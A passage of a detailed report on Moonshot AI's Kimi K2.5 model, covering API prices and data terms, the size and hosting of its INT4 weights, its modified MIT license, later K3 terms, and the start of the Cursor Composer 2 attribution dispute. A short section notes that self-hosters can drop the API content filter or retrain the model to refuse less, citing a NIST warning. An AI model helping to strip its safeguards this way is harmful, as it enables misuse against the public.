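| K2 Thinking | $0.60 | $0.15 | $2.50 | $0.30 |
| K2 Thinking Turbo | $1.15 | $0.15 | $8.00 | $0.46 |

K2.5 cost 48% less than Turbo for new input, 33% less for cached input and 63% less for output. But Turbo customers were paying extra for speed, so the two services weren't equivalent.

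K2.5 charged the same price for new input as standard K2 Thinking, but 5 cents less per million tokens of cached input and 50 cents (20%) more per million tokens of output. It was therefore cheaper overall only if a customer used more than ten cached tokens for every output token. The coding session used about 65 cached tokens per output token, so it was cheaper on K2.5. A short math question with 25,000 tokens of reasoning would have cost about 7.5 cents on K2.5, compared with 6.3 cents on K2 Thinking.

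The new prices therefore favored agents, which reread a long history many times and write relatively little. This fits how Moonshot promoted K2.5. But these comparisons all assume that each model uses the same number of tokens, and a model that needed fewer steps to finish a task could have been cheaper even at higher prices.

### Terms for API customers

Moonshot AI made stronger privacy promises to API customers than to people who used the Kimi website. The company states in *Data processing & security*, a help page for the API, that it doesn't use customers' inputs or the model's outputs to train or improve its models. It also promises to encrypt data in transit and keep each customer's data separate.

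Moonshot does not give a retention period there. It says it uses the data only to fulfill the current request and does not store it persistently "for training purposes." That wording would allow it to keep some data for other reasons, such as investigating abuse. Caching also requires a provider to hold processed text for at least a short time. Customers could delete uploaded files at any time, and Moonshot says deletion removes the data from its server. A company that strictly limits how long suppliers may hold its data would have needed a more specific commitment in a contract.

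A help page is also easier to change than a contract, so a customer with confidential data would have been wise to check the promise about training against Moonshot's platform agreement.

The API checked content for prohibited material, such as violence and illegal activity, and returned an error when it found any. Customers who thought the check was wrong could send the request's ID to support. Anyone running the downloaded weights decides whether to add such a filter.

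The website and app had less favorable terms on training. Moonshot AI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which took effect six days before K2.5's release, let the company use people's prompts and replies unless they opted out. According to Moonshot AI's *Data Usage and Sharing*, the opt-out covers a whole account, including old conversations, and people can't apply it to a single chat or file. Moonshot AI stores this consumer data in mainland China, but its API help page doesn't give a storage location.

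| Subject | API help page | Website and app terms, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use for training | No | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| Data retention | No period given; customers can delete uploaded files | Moonshot deletes personal data when an account closes, apart from what the law or a contract requires it to keep |
| Use of outputs | Not covered | Users own outputs but may not use the service to build competing products or models without permission |
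| Governing law | Not covered | Singapore, with arbitration there |

The separate platform agreement set the limits on outputs and the governing law for API customers. The January consumer terms may not have applied to them unchanged, because those terms were for purposes such as personal use and research, while Moonshot sold the API to businesses.

The consumer terms banned using the service to train a competing model, even if the user owned the answers. Of the consumer rules, this one would have mattered most to developers if the platform agreement contained something similar, because companies often use a large model's answers to train a smaller, cheaper one. Anyone planning to do this through the API needed to check the agreement first.

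Consumers also had to negotiate disputes for up to 60 days before starting arbitration at the Singapore International Arbitration Centre, and had to file any claim within a year. Moonshot limited its liability to $100 or the amount the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater, so free users could usually recover no more than $100.

Moonshot AI's *Community Guidelines* set different rules for Kimi Code. Members could use it for their own work but couldn't resell access or repackage its abilities as a service.

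### Reported revenue and demand

Unnamed sources told reporters that Moonshot's revenue rose sharply in the first 20 days after K2.5's release, and that its annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million by early March 2026. They also said computing capacity was tight. As a private company, Moonshot does not have to publish accounts that would confirm the revenue claims.

Annual recurring revenue estimates a year's income from current sales, often by multiplying the latest month by 12. A figure of $100 million means about $8.3 million a month, and Moonshot may not have received $100 million yet. The estimate is less reliable for an API than for a subscription because customers who pay per token can stop at any time.

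The company-wide total would include Kimi memberships as well as the API, so it can't show how much K2.5's API earned. To bring in $8.3 million a month from the API alone, Moonshot would have had to sell the equivalent of about 34 million of the 20-call sessions described above. Revenue is also a poor guide to profit, since each session used expensive computing equipment.

The report of tight capacity is plausible. In its guide for K2.6, Moonshot AI tells developers to keep simultaneous calls low and to retry calls when the service is overloaded. But other API companies give similar advice in normal conditions, so this doesn't show how often K2.5 customers had to wait.

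## The published weights and what it takes to run them

People running K2.5 from the published files were unaffected when Moonshot closed the API in August. A full copy is about 595 gigabytes. To run it at the speed people expect from a chatbot, an operator needs a server with several data-center graphics processors (GPUs).

### What is in the repository

The K2.5 repository on Hugging Face consists almost entirely of weights. Moonshot AI's file list shows one 995 MB file followed by a long series of 9.81 GB files. K2.5 has 61 layers, the stages of calculation that every token passes through, and 60 of them contain experts. Moonshot probably saved one expert layer per file, in which case the sixty files would total 589 GB.

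The other files are tiny by comparison. They include a model card (a description of the model with its test scores), the license, notices about third-party software, a deployment guide, configuration files and the Python code that defines the model's structure. They also include a chat template, which turns a list of messages into a single text input for the model.

Moonshot corrected the template on January 29, two days after the release. According to its model card, *Kimi K2.5*, it removed the default system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's first message, because the prompt could confuse users and cause unexpected behavior. It also fixed an incorrect marker for images and video. Anyone who had already downloaded the files had to download the new template to get these fixes.

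### What Moonshot did not publish

The European Open Source AI Index checks how much of a model its developer has released. Its entry *Kimi K2.5*, in a version from April 2026, contains the following:

| Item | Entry for K2.5 |
|---|---|
| Training data, base model | Blank |
| Training data, finished model | Blank |
| Weights, base model | None found |
| Weights, finished model | On Hugging Face |
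| Training code | No code in the GitHub repository |
| Code documentation | None, because there is no code |
| Hardware and architecture | Sufficient information in the technical report |
| Preprint | The technical report |
| Peer-reviewed paper | Blank |
| Model card | On Hugging Face |
| Datasheet describing the data | Blank |
| License | Modified MIT |

The training data does not appear to have been released. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5*, announces only the release of the finished model. It describes the training data by type and quantity, including image captions, video and screenshots of operating systems. Without the data, outsiders cannot check it for copyrighted text or for questions from the tests Moonshot used to score the model.

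The documents also show no release of the server software behind Agent mode and Agent Swarm. For programming, people who run the weights themselves can use Kimi Code, which Moonshot recommends as the best agent software for K2.5.

### How INT4 produces a 595 GB model

Developers commonly store each language model parameter in 16 bits (two bytes), which would put K2.5's 1.04 trillion parameters at about 2,080 GB. Moonshot instead used INT4, which stores a parameter in four bits (half a byte). The total would be 520 GB if INT4 applied to every parameter and needed no extra information.

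Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software stores each parameter as a whole number from −8 to 7. To read the parameter back, it multiplies that number by a scale shared by a small group of parameters. If the scale is 0.02, for example, the software stores a parameter of 0.066 as 3 and reads it back as 0.06.

Moonshot applied INT4 only to the experts, which hold nearly all the parameters. The model card gives the dimensions needed to count them. Each expert has three grids of 7,168 × 2,048 numbers, and there are 384 such experts in each of 60 layers, for a total of 1.015 trillion parameters. The published size fits a scale of two bytes for every 32 parameters:

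| Part | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Expert parameters | 1.015 trillion × 0.5 bytes | 507 GB |
| Scales | 1.015 trillion ÷ 32 × 2 bytes | 63 GB |
| Everything else, mostly at 16 bits | Remainder | About 25 GB |
| Total | | 595 GB |

The group size of 32 is an inference, but it also fits the sizes of the individual files. At that group size, the experts in one layer take up 9.5 GB, which leaves 0.3 GB of each 9.81 GB file for the layer's other parts.

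Rounding a model's parameters after training can make it noticeably worse, especially if it writes long chains of reasoning. *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* says Moonshot AI therefore introduced INT4 during the last phase of that model's training, so that the model could adapt to the rounded values. Moonshot reported that this roughly doubled generation speed, and it ran all of K2 Thinking's published tests at INT4. K2.5 uses the same method, so its public files are the form of the model that Moonshot trained for use, and there is no reason to consider them a reduced version.

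### Memory and speed on a large server

NVIDIA's H200, a data center GPU, has 141 GB of memory. A server with eight of them has 1,128 GB, according to Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*. K2.5's weights fill just over half of that. The remaining 533 GB is for the running software and the intermediate results it stores for each conversation, which take up more space as conversations get longer and more people use the server.

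*Kimi K2.5*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that makes compressed versions of models, gives "at least 4× H200 GPUs" as the typical requirement. Four H200s have 564 GB of memory, 31 GB too little for the weights alone, so this could work only if part of the model stayed in the server's ordinary memory, which is slower. vLLM's guide, *moonshotai/Kimi-K2.5*, suggests eight H200s or about 640 GB of GPU memory. The second option would leave only 45 GB for everything besides the weights. The guide labels this setup BF16, a 16-bit format, but a 16-bit copy would need more than three times as much memory.

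The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, measured K2.5's speed on eight H200 GPUs in their guide, *Kimi K2.5*. With one request at a time and short prompts and replies, the server generated 106 tokens per second, and the average reply took four seconds. With up to 16 requests at once, it generated 258 tokens per second in total, or about 19 for each user. With up to 100, it generated 254 in total, and the average reply took about three minutes.

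Total throughput should normally rise with more users, and it briefly reached about 1,200 tokens per second in the busiest test, so better settings could probably have improved the average greatly. At the measured rate, a full day of input and output would have cost about $79 at Moonshot's API prices. Renting eight H200s for a day costs far more. A company with a similar workload would have needed much higher throughput, or a reason other than price, to justify running its own server.

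### vLLM, SGLang and KTransformers

Moonshot recommends three programs for running K2.5: vLLM, SGLang and KTransformers. Programs of this kind, known as inference engines, load the weights and answer requests from other software. The vLLM command for an eight-GPU server fits on a few lines:

```
vllm serve moonshotai/Kimi-K2.5 \
  --trust-remote-code \
  --tensor-parallel-size 8 \
  --reasoning-parser kimi_k2 \
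  --tool-call-parser kimi_k2
```

The number 8 makes vLLM split the calculations in each layer across eight GPUs. The two parsers separate K2.5's reasoning and tool calls from the text of the answer. The `--trust-remote-code` option lets vLLM run the Python code that comes with the weights, so a careful operator would check that code first, especially if the copy comes from someone other than Moonshot. The SGLang command is similar.

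According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2.5 Deployment Guide*, operators needed development versions of vLLM and SGLang at launch because the stable releases did not yet include the features for handling K2.5's reasoning.

KTransformers, which works with SGLang, is for machines without enough GPU memory to hold the whole model. It keeps some experts on the GPUs and runs the rest on the CPUs. In Moonshot's example, the GPUs hold 180 of the 384 experts. On a machine with eight NVIDIA L20 GPUs and two Intel server CPUs, this setup processed prompts at 640 tokens per second and generated 24.5 tokens per second while handling 48 requests. Moonshot does not specify whether the 24.5 figure is the total for all requests or the rate for each. If it is the total, each request received about one token every two seconds.

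### Moving a program from the official API

Programs written for the official API need few changes to work with vLLM or SGLang, since both accept requests in OpenAI's format. But the setting for Instant mode is different. The first line below is for the official API and the second is for the two engines:

```json
{"thinking": {"type": "disabled"}}
{"chat_template_kwargs": {"thinking": false}}
```

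On a self-hosted server, the engine passes the setting to the chat template, which prepares the prompt for a direct answer. K2.5 thinks by default, as the deployment guide confirms, so a developer who changes only the server's address may find that it now reasons before every reply.

Operators can also choose their own sampling settings, such as a temperature of zero or five answers per request, neither of which the official API allowed. Moonshot recommends the same temperatures it fixed on its API. The examples in SGLang's guide use 0.7, which isn't the recommended temperature for either mode.

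Video is harder to replace because Moonshot supported it only on its own API, and the closure in August removed the only way it had listed for developers to use it. Before then, one user had asked on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page about video support in vLLM and SGLang.

### K2.5 on personal computers

Hobbyists have run K2.5 on much smaller machines by loading only the experts needed for each token from the computer's solid-state drive into memory (Willison, 2026). One person ran it this way on a MacBook Pro with 96 GB of memory. Another, Daniel Isaac, reached about 1.7 tokens per second on a 128 GB Apple M4 Max, according to Willison.

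The experts that K2.5 selects for a single token take up about 12 GB at INT4. If the laptop had read all of these experts from its drive, generating 1.7 tokens per second would have required reading 20 GB per second, several times what a laptop drive can manage. The software therefore probably kept frequently used experts in memory, or the weights were smaller than the published ones.

Unsloth's smallest version averages about 1.8 bits per parameter and takes up 240 GB. The company estimates that it runs at about 10 tokens per second on a computer with 256 GB of ordinary memory and one 24 GB GPU. Borecraft's *768GB of cheap Intel Optane DIMM memory sticks* (2026) reports roughly 4 tokens per second on another single-GPU system. That system's Optane memory, which is slower and cheaper than ordinary memory, was large enough for the full model.

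Two Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each can also hold the full model. The best available figure for K2.5's speed on such a pair is about 21 tokens per second, which Tenten's *How to Run Kimi K2.5 Locally on Mac Studio M3 Ultra* takes from tests posted on a developer forum. Results for closely related models make this figure plausible. K2 Thinking ran at 15 tokens per second on two of these machines, and *MLX g32 bf16 conversion for TP=2 Mac Studios*, a user-written guide to the later K2.7 Code, reports a speed similar to the one Tenten cites. In the K2 Thinking run, each Mac handled different layers, so one had to wait for the other. The K2.7 Code setup divided the work within each layer, which may explain why it was faster.

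The table shows how long a user would wait at these speeds for a 500-token answer and for the 25,000 tokens that K2.5 used on average per AIME 2025 problem.

| Hardware | Tokens per second | 500 tokens | 25,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 GB laptop | 1.7 | 5 minutes | 4 hours |
| One GPU and 768 GB of Optane | 4 | 2 minutes | 1.7 hours |
| One 24 GB GPU and 256 GB of memory, 240 GB version | 10 | 50 seconds | 42 minutes |
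| Two 512 GB Mac Studios | 21 | 24 seconds | 20 minutes |
| Eight H200s, one user | 106 for short replies, 65 for long ones | 5 seconds | 6 minutes |

The laptop run is a technical achievement but too slow for conversation. It might suit a short job that can run overnight. The Macs are fast enough for one patient person using Instant mode, but an agent that makes dozens of calls would still be slow. These times exclude reading the prompt, which can take a long time on a personal computer if the prompt includes a large document.

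Buying a pair of Macs doesn't save money either. Willison put their price at about $10,000 each. Running day and night at 21 tokens per second, they would generate 1.8 million tokens a day. Moonshot charged $5.44 for that many, so recovering the $20,000 would take about ten years, ignoring electricity and the price of input tokens. Privacy and protection against the model being withdrawn are better reasons to buy them.

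The smaller versions may also have lost some of K2.5's abilities. *GSQ* (2026), a paper about extreme compression, tested whether a 2-bit K2.5 could still use tools in agent tasks such as using databases and shopping online. It reports that prompt formatting often failed and that testing became extremely slow. Tenten adds that llama.cpp, a popular program for running compressed models on personal computers, did not fully support K2.5's image input.

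### NVIDIA's and AMD's versions

NVIDIA and AMD have converted K2.5 to four-bit formats that suit their newer GPUs. These versions are mainly meant to run faster, since the original already uses four bits for most of its parameters.

NVIDIA (2026) published its version on February 2, six days after Moonshot's release. It expanded the INT4 weights to 16 bits and then compressed them to NVFP4, a format for its Blackwell GPUs. It also compressed the activations, the intermediate values that the experts work on. NVIDIA chose the scales for those values by running news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail through the model. Anyone using this version has to follow NVIDIA's license as well as Moonshot's.

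NVIDIA compared the two versions on four tests:

| Test | Original, Moonshot's score | Original, NVIDIA's run | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 87.1 | 86.9 | 87.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 85.0 | 84.7 | 84.0 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 48.7 | 47.7 | 48.7 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 96.1 | 96.5 | 96.3 |

The conversion changed no score by more than one point, and Moonshot's and NVIDIA's results for the original differ by as much. Any loss on these tests was therefore too small to detect. None of the four tests covers image input or long agent tasks, where a loss might be easier to see.

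NVIDIA's example uses four GPUs instead of eight because Blackwell GPUs have more memory, so the lower number doesn't show that the new format is much smaller. vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K2.5 Usage Guide* also shows how to run Moonshot's original files on four Blackwell GPUs.

AMD's version uses a similar format called MXFP4. In vLLM's tests, it scored 97% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The score stayed the same when vLLM also stored each conversation's intermediate results in eight bits, which increased throughput by 27% on long prompts. The tests don't include a score for the original K2.5, so they are better evidence about the storage change than about the conversion. Owners of AMD's MI300X and MI355X GPUs can also run Moonshot's original files.

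One user reported on Moonshot's Hugging Face page that neither vLLM nor SGLang could run the original INT4 files on the GB10, a newer NVIDIA chip.

### What Moonshot can no longer control

When Moonshot fixed a problem on its own API, every customer got the fix, but the January 29 correction to the published files reached only those who downloaded them afterward. Moonshot cannot update the earlier copies and may not know who has them.

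Moonshot cannot recall the published weights. At least two other Hugging Face users have duplicated the repository under their own accounts, so deleting Moonshot's page would not remove K2.5 from the site, let alone from private machines. If someone found a serious flaw in the model, Moonshot could publish a warning and a better version, but each operator would decide whether to switch.

Limits on use are also much weaker, because people who run the weights can leave out the content filter that Moonshot applied on its API, replace the system prompt or retrain the model. Moonshot's deployment guide includes instructions for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The guide's example machine has two consumer graphics cards, both NVIDIA 4090s, but almost 2,000 GB of memory. It processes 44.55 tokens per second, so one pass through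 10 million tokens of training text would take about two and a half days.

Most people retrain a model for ordinary reasons, such as teaching it a company's terminology, but retraining can also make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, warns that people who host an open-weights model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well it resists jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model ignore its rules). The warning appears in an assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, but applies to open-weights models in general.

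CAISI, the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, made that assessment. It found that GLM-5.2's safeguards let the model help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the US models in the comparison. GLM-5.2 appeared potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weights models in the evaluation. These results apply to the model as its developer released it, and a modified copy could behave differently.

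Government evaluators have also tested Moonshot models from before and after K2.5. CAISI evaluated K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers the much larger K3, which the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested before the planned release of its weights. The timing matters because a developer can still delay or cancel a release at that stage.

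Neither result can substitute for a test of K2.5, which had more training than K2 Thinking and is less than half the size of K3. A safety score for K2.5 would also depend on how the evaluators ran it, because a test through the official API would have included Moonshot's content filter, which the downloaded weights lack.

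## The license text

K2.5's weights are under the MIT License, a short text that programmers have used for decades to give software away, with one sentence added at the end. Moonshot AI introduced this modified license with K2 in July 2025 (*Modified MIT License*, 2025). Willison's *13 posts tagged “kimi”* (2026) quotes the sentence added for K2.5, which differs from K2's only in the model's name.

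### What the MIT text permits

Anyone who obtains a copy may "use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell copies" of the software. A company can therefore build K2.5 into a paid product, or retrain it on private data and sell the result without publishing its changes. It can also sublicense the model under its own terms. Nobody has to register with Moonshot or pay it a fee, however large their business is.

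The license also lists no forbidden uses, so someone who downloads the weights can use K2.5 to compete with Moonshot. Only ordinary law limits what they do with it.

The MIT text's one condition is that every copy or "substantial portion" of the software must include the copyright notice and the permission text. Someone who uploads a retrained K2.5 has to include the license file. A company that keeps the model on its servers and sends customers only the answers hasn't given anyone a copy, so the condition doesn't apply. The extra parameters that people train with LoRA are a harder case, because they include none of Moonshot's parameters but are useless without them.

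The MIT License was written for programs, and it covers "this software and associated documentation files" without mentioning weights. Moonshot's model card applies the license to both the code and the weights, according to the copy on FriendliAI's site.

The MIT text ends with a disclaimer that Moonshot provides K2.5 "as is" and accepts no liability for damage from its use. Moonshot also gives no warranty of "noninfringement," meaning it doesn't promise that using the model won't infringe other people's rights. If a publisher sued a company because K2.5 had reproduced a copyrighted article, the company would have to defend itself without Moonshot's help. The company would also struggle to judge that risk in advance because Moonshot hasn't published the training data.

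### When a product has to display the name

Moonshot's added sentence covers companies that use K2.5, or a derivative work, for a commercial product or service with more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. These companies must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 on the product's user interface. The revenue threshold equals $240 million a year, so the requirement affects few businesses.

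These four invented cases show how it works:

| Case | Monthly users | Monthly revenue | Must it display the name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university researcher's experiments | A few colleagues | None | No, because there is no commercial product |
| A start-up's writing app | 2 million | $3 million | No, because it is below both limits |
| A bank's internal search tool | 50,000 employees | None from the tool | Probably not, because the bank doesn't sell the tool |
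| A legal research service | 5,000 lawyers | $25 million | Yes, because exceeding one limit is enough |

The start-up would have to watch its growth, since the license has no grace period. The license also doesn't specify whether one unusually good month is enough to trigger the requirement. A tax-filing app might earn $25 million in April and $2 million in every other month. Read literally, the license would require the app to display the name only in April, which Moonshot probably didn't intend.

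The bank's position is less certain than the table suggests, because the requirement depends on whether the company uses K2.5 "for" a commercial product. A search tool for staff seems safe. But if the bank's programmers use K2.5 to write code for a banking app with 150 million users, the bank has arguably used K2.5 for the app, even though the app doesn't run on it. The more natural reading is that the requirement applies only to products that run on K2.5, since otherwise a company would have to credit every model its programmers had used.

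On launch day, a commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, asked why Moonshot didn't just charge such companies $1 million. Another replied that Moonshot probably valued the free advertising more. A third compared the requirement to the site-search widgets Google once gave away, which helped make its name known. These are guesses, but they fit the terms, since a credit in a product with 100 million users could be worth a lot to a company few people outside China knew.

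### Product revenue or company revenue

The $20 million limit most likely refers to the product's revenue, not the company's total, because Moonshot's wording applies the user and revenue limits to "products or services". A manufacturer with billions in sales could therefore put K2.5 into a small paid app without displaying the name.

A developer that wants a revenue limit to cover the whole company can say so in the license. Willison (2026), in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*, quotes the license of Devstral 2, a coding model from the French company Mistral. That license is also a modified MIT text with a limit of $20 million a month, but it counts the "global consolidated monthly revenue of your company." It is also much harsher, because a company above the limit loses all its rights under the license.

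What counts as the product can still be unclear. If an office suite earns $30 million a month and uses K2.5 only for its translation button, the suite is above the limit, but the button may have no revenue of its own. The suite's owner could argue that translation is a separate service, and that argument would be stronger if customers paid for translation separately.

### Retrained models and models trained on outputs

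The requirement also covers "derivative works," the copyright term for works based on an earlier one, such as a translation of a novel. A retrained or compressed K2.5 almost certainly qualifies, since its parameters are altered versions of Moonshot's. A company that sells a retrained K2.5 under its own brand still has to display "Kimi K2.5" once the product exceeds either limit.

Distilling K2.5 means training a smaller model on its answers. The smaller model contains none of K2.5's parameters, so it probably isn't a derivative work of the software. The license also doesn't claim any rights over K2.5's answers.

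The Chinese developer MiniMax wrote a broader rule for its own model. Anyone who uses MiniMax's materials to "create, train, fine tune, or otherwise improve" another model and distributes that model must put "MiniMax" at the start of that model's name. Moonshot didn't include a similar rule, which is another reason to read its requirement narrowly.

### What counts as prominent

Moonshot's license requires the display to be in the user interface but doesn't specify its size, position or duration. MiniMax also accepts a credit on a related website or in a blog post, an about page or the product's documentation, but a blog post alone would not satisfy Moonshot's wording.

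A line such as "Powered by Kimi K2.5" beside the text box would clearly be enough, but a mention three menus deep probably wouldn't, because most people would never see it. Between these, a company could reasonably put the name in the model selection menu or on the startup screen.

The license makes no exception for products without a screen, such as a telephone service that uses K2.5 to write replies for a computer voice to read aloud, or an API that gives customers only a web address and a key. The sensible course would be to put the model's name somewhere customers will see it, such as their account page, or to ask Moonshot.

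### Customers of a host

Suppose a video app with 150 million users rents K2.5 from a host. Moonshot's license probably doesn't bind the app's owner. The license grants permission to people "obtaining a copy" of the software, but the owner only sends requests and receives answers, so it never obtains a copy and doesn't need the permission. The host has a copy, but the video app isn't one of the host's products.

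Moonshot may think the display requirement also binds a host's customers. Its license for the later K3 exempts people who use that model through Moonshot's official products or "certified inference partners" from the display requirement. That exemption would have little purpose if a host's customers were not otherwise bound. A large company using K2.5 through a host would therefore be wise to display the name, since doing so takes almost no effort.

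Hosts can also impose their own contract terms on customers. Databricks, a data and AI company, forbids customers to remove attribution from the Kimi models it offers or to use the models' output to build anything that competes with those models. A developer might therefore be free to distill K2.5 on its own machines but not to distill a Kimi model hosted by Databricks.

### If a company leaves the name out

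The license sets no penalty for leaving the name out and no deadline for fixing the mistake. Moonshot's legal options would depend partly on whether a court treated the display requirement as a condition of the license or as a separate promise. If it is a condition, a company that ignores it is using K2.5 without permission and may be infringing copyright. If it is only a promise, Moonshot could sue for breach of contract but would have to show its losses from the missing credit.

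The MIT text grants its rights "subject to the following conditions," which favors the first reading. But Moonshot put its own sentence at the end, after the disclaimer, and wrote it as an instruction ("you shall"). In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that the attribution terms of an open-source license were conditions the author could enforce through copyright. Moonshot would probably rely on that case in an American court. It would also have to show that copyright protects a model's parameters, which is unsettled because a computer calculates them during training.

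### The dispute over "open source"

In its launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot called K2.5 "the most powerful open-source model to date." The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K2.5* repeated the claim in its opening sentence but changed the term to "open-weight." Willison had already objected to the term "open source" when K2 came out under the same terms, describing that model as open weights but not open source. He calls Moonshot's license "janky," his label for licenses that don't match the Open Source Initiative (OSI) definition of open source.

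The OSI is a nonprofit that reviews software licenses. Its Open Source Definition has ten criteria, and the plain MIT License meets all of them. Moonshot's addition conflicts most clearly with the rule against discriminating between persons or groups, because it puts an obligation on large businesses that small ones don't have. The addition is also written as if every product has a screen, which is a problem under the criterion that a license can't depend on a particular style of interface.

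The best reply is that the OSI has accepted a similar obligation before. In 2007 it approved the Common Public Attribution License, which lets a developer require everyone who distributes a program, whatever their size, to display a prominent credit in its user interface. Moonshot could argue that its own license should also count as open source because it is less demanding, sparing small users a duty that the OSI would have allowed it to impose on everyone.

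ScanCode LicenseDB, a database for identifying software licenses, classifies Moonshot's text as "Permissive," which supports the view that the burden is light. But it also gives the text a separate identifier from MIT's. Moonshot likewise lists the license as "other" in the metadata of its model card, *Kimi K2.5*, and names it "modified-mit." A company that automatically approves MIT software would still have to review K2.5 separately.

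Willison is right about the formal definition, though the difference matters little to most users. A more basic objection would remain even if Moonshot deleted its sentence. In 2024 the OSI published a separate definition for AI systems, which requires a developer to release the training code and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Moonshot released neither the code nor enough detail about the data.

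One participant in the launch-day Hacker News discussion pointed out that outsiders can't check whether a developer built in deliberate biases if they have only the weights. The MIT License lets people study what they receive, but it can't give them material that Moonshot didn't release.

### A second license on top

Users of NVIDIA's compressed K2.5 have to follow both NVIDIA's license and Moonshot's, which *Kimi K2.5 NVFP4* (2026) lists only under "additional information." NVIDIA can add its own license because the MIT text allows people to modify the software and sublicense it on other terms.

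The main effect is that the user now also has an agreement with NVIDIA. In it, last modified in October 2025, NVIDIA (2025) confirms that its models can be used commercially and that people may create and distribute their own versions. NVIDIA also tells users to read and accept the terms before using a model.

Moonshot's terms also apply to NVIDIA's version, because NVIDIA can pass on only the rights it received. A product with $25 million in monthly revenue would have to display "Kimi K2.5" whichever version it ran. NVIDIA doesn't explain how the two licenses fit together, and the words "additional information" could suggest that Moonshot's terms are optional. A company that doesn't want NVIDIA's terms can download the original from Moonshot and compress it itself.

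### What changed with K3

Moonshot kept the Modified MIT License for K2.6 in April 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.6*, but it wrote a new license for K3, whose weights it released on July 27. The new license, in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, settles several questions that the K2.5 license leaves open and is much stricter for companies that sell access to models.

| Subject | K2.5 | K3 |
|---|---|---|
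| Weights | Not mentioned in the license | Named as part of the software |
| Displaying the name | Products above 100 million monthly users or $20 million a month | Same limits |
| Internal use | Not mentioned | Exempt from the display and hosting rules |
| Selling access to the model | Allowed without an agreement | Larger companies need a separate agreement with Moonshot |
| Legal compliance | Not mentioned | Users must follow applicable laws |

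The hosting rule applies to any company with a "Model as a Service" business. Moonshot defines this as giving others access to a language model in a way that lets them control its inputs, settings or training data, for example through an API. The definition excludes finished products with a model built into particular features, as well as services that only pass requests to someone else's model.

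Such a company must sign an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have total revenue of more than $20 million over any 12 months. The display rule uses the same amount, but this threshold covers a year instead of a month and counts all of the group's revenue. A company with $24 million a year from consulting and $1 million from hosting would need an agreement. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope*, an analysis of the release, calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

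The rule may also affect more than hosting, because it covers "any commercial purpose." A large cloud company that already sells access to other models would apparently need an agreement even to use K3 in its own shopping assistant. The exemption for internal use wouldn't apply, because customers would see the assistant's answers.

The K3 terms expressly cover derivative works, so hosts can't avoid the rule by using a converted copy. NVIDIA's converted copy, *Kimi-K3 NVFP4* (2026), again combines an NVIDIA license with Moonshot's. The rule didn't deter other hosts, though. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers offering K3 through the reseller OpenRouter on the day the weights came out.

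Moonshot also changed how it describes its models. Willison credits the company for consistently calling K3 "open weight" rather than "open source." A user in a Hugging Face discussion thought even "open weight" was too generous, because large hosts need Moonshot's permission. But the term normally means only that people can download the parameters, as they can with K3.

None of this affects K2.5, whose license has no end date and no clause that lets Moonshot change the terms later. A host of any size can therefore still sell access to K2.5 without an agreement. A cloud company that can't agree on terms with Moonshot has a reason to keep offering the older model.

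### The terms for K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro, its current flagship, in early November 2026. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the model was available for "independent deployment," but did not discuss the conditions. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* again uses the term "open-weight."

The license label on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* is "kimi-k3.1-pro," so the model has its own license rather than the Modified MIT License. Its terms may closely follow K3's, since the two models are the same size and came out less than four months apart, but the label alone doesn't establish that. A company moving from K2.5 to K3.1 Pro should read the new license before selling anything based on the model, especially if it also hosts models for others.

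## Cursor's use of K2.5 and the attribution clause

The best-known dispute over the K2.5 license involved Cursor, an AI coding editor from the San Francisco company Anysphere (also commonly called Cursor), and was mostly over within two days. The editor had more than a million daily users and 50,000 business customers, according to a letter to the company from the House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026).

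### The launch and the identifier

Cursor released Composer 2, a coding model for its editor, on March 19, 2026. The launch post, *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), credited the improvement over Composer 1.5 to Cursor's "first continued pretraining run." Continued pretraining means training an existing model further on a large amount of new data. Cursor didn't name the model it had started from. It charged $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, slightly less than Moonshot charged for K2.5.

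A developer who posts on X as Fynn found the answer within hours, as VentureBeat reported. Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that sits between an application and the internet and can record what passes. The requests contained this model identifier:

```
accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast
```

"k2p5" stands for K2.5 and "rl" for reinforcement learning, while "0317" is probably March 17, two days before the launch. Fynn wrote that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL" and that Cursor could at least have renamed it. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for Composer 1.5 and soon blocked it for Composer 2.

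### Moonshot's deleted posts

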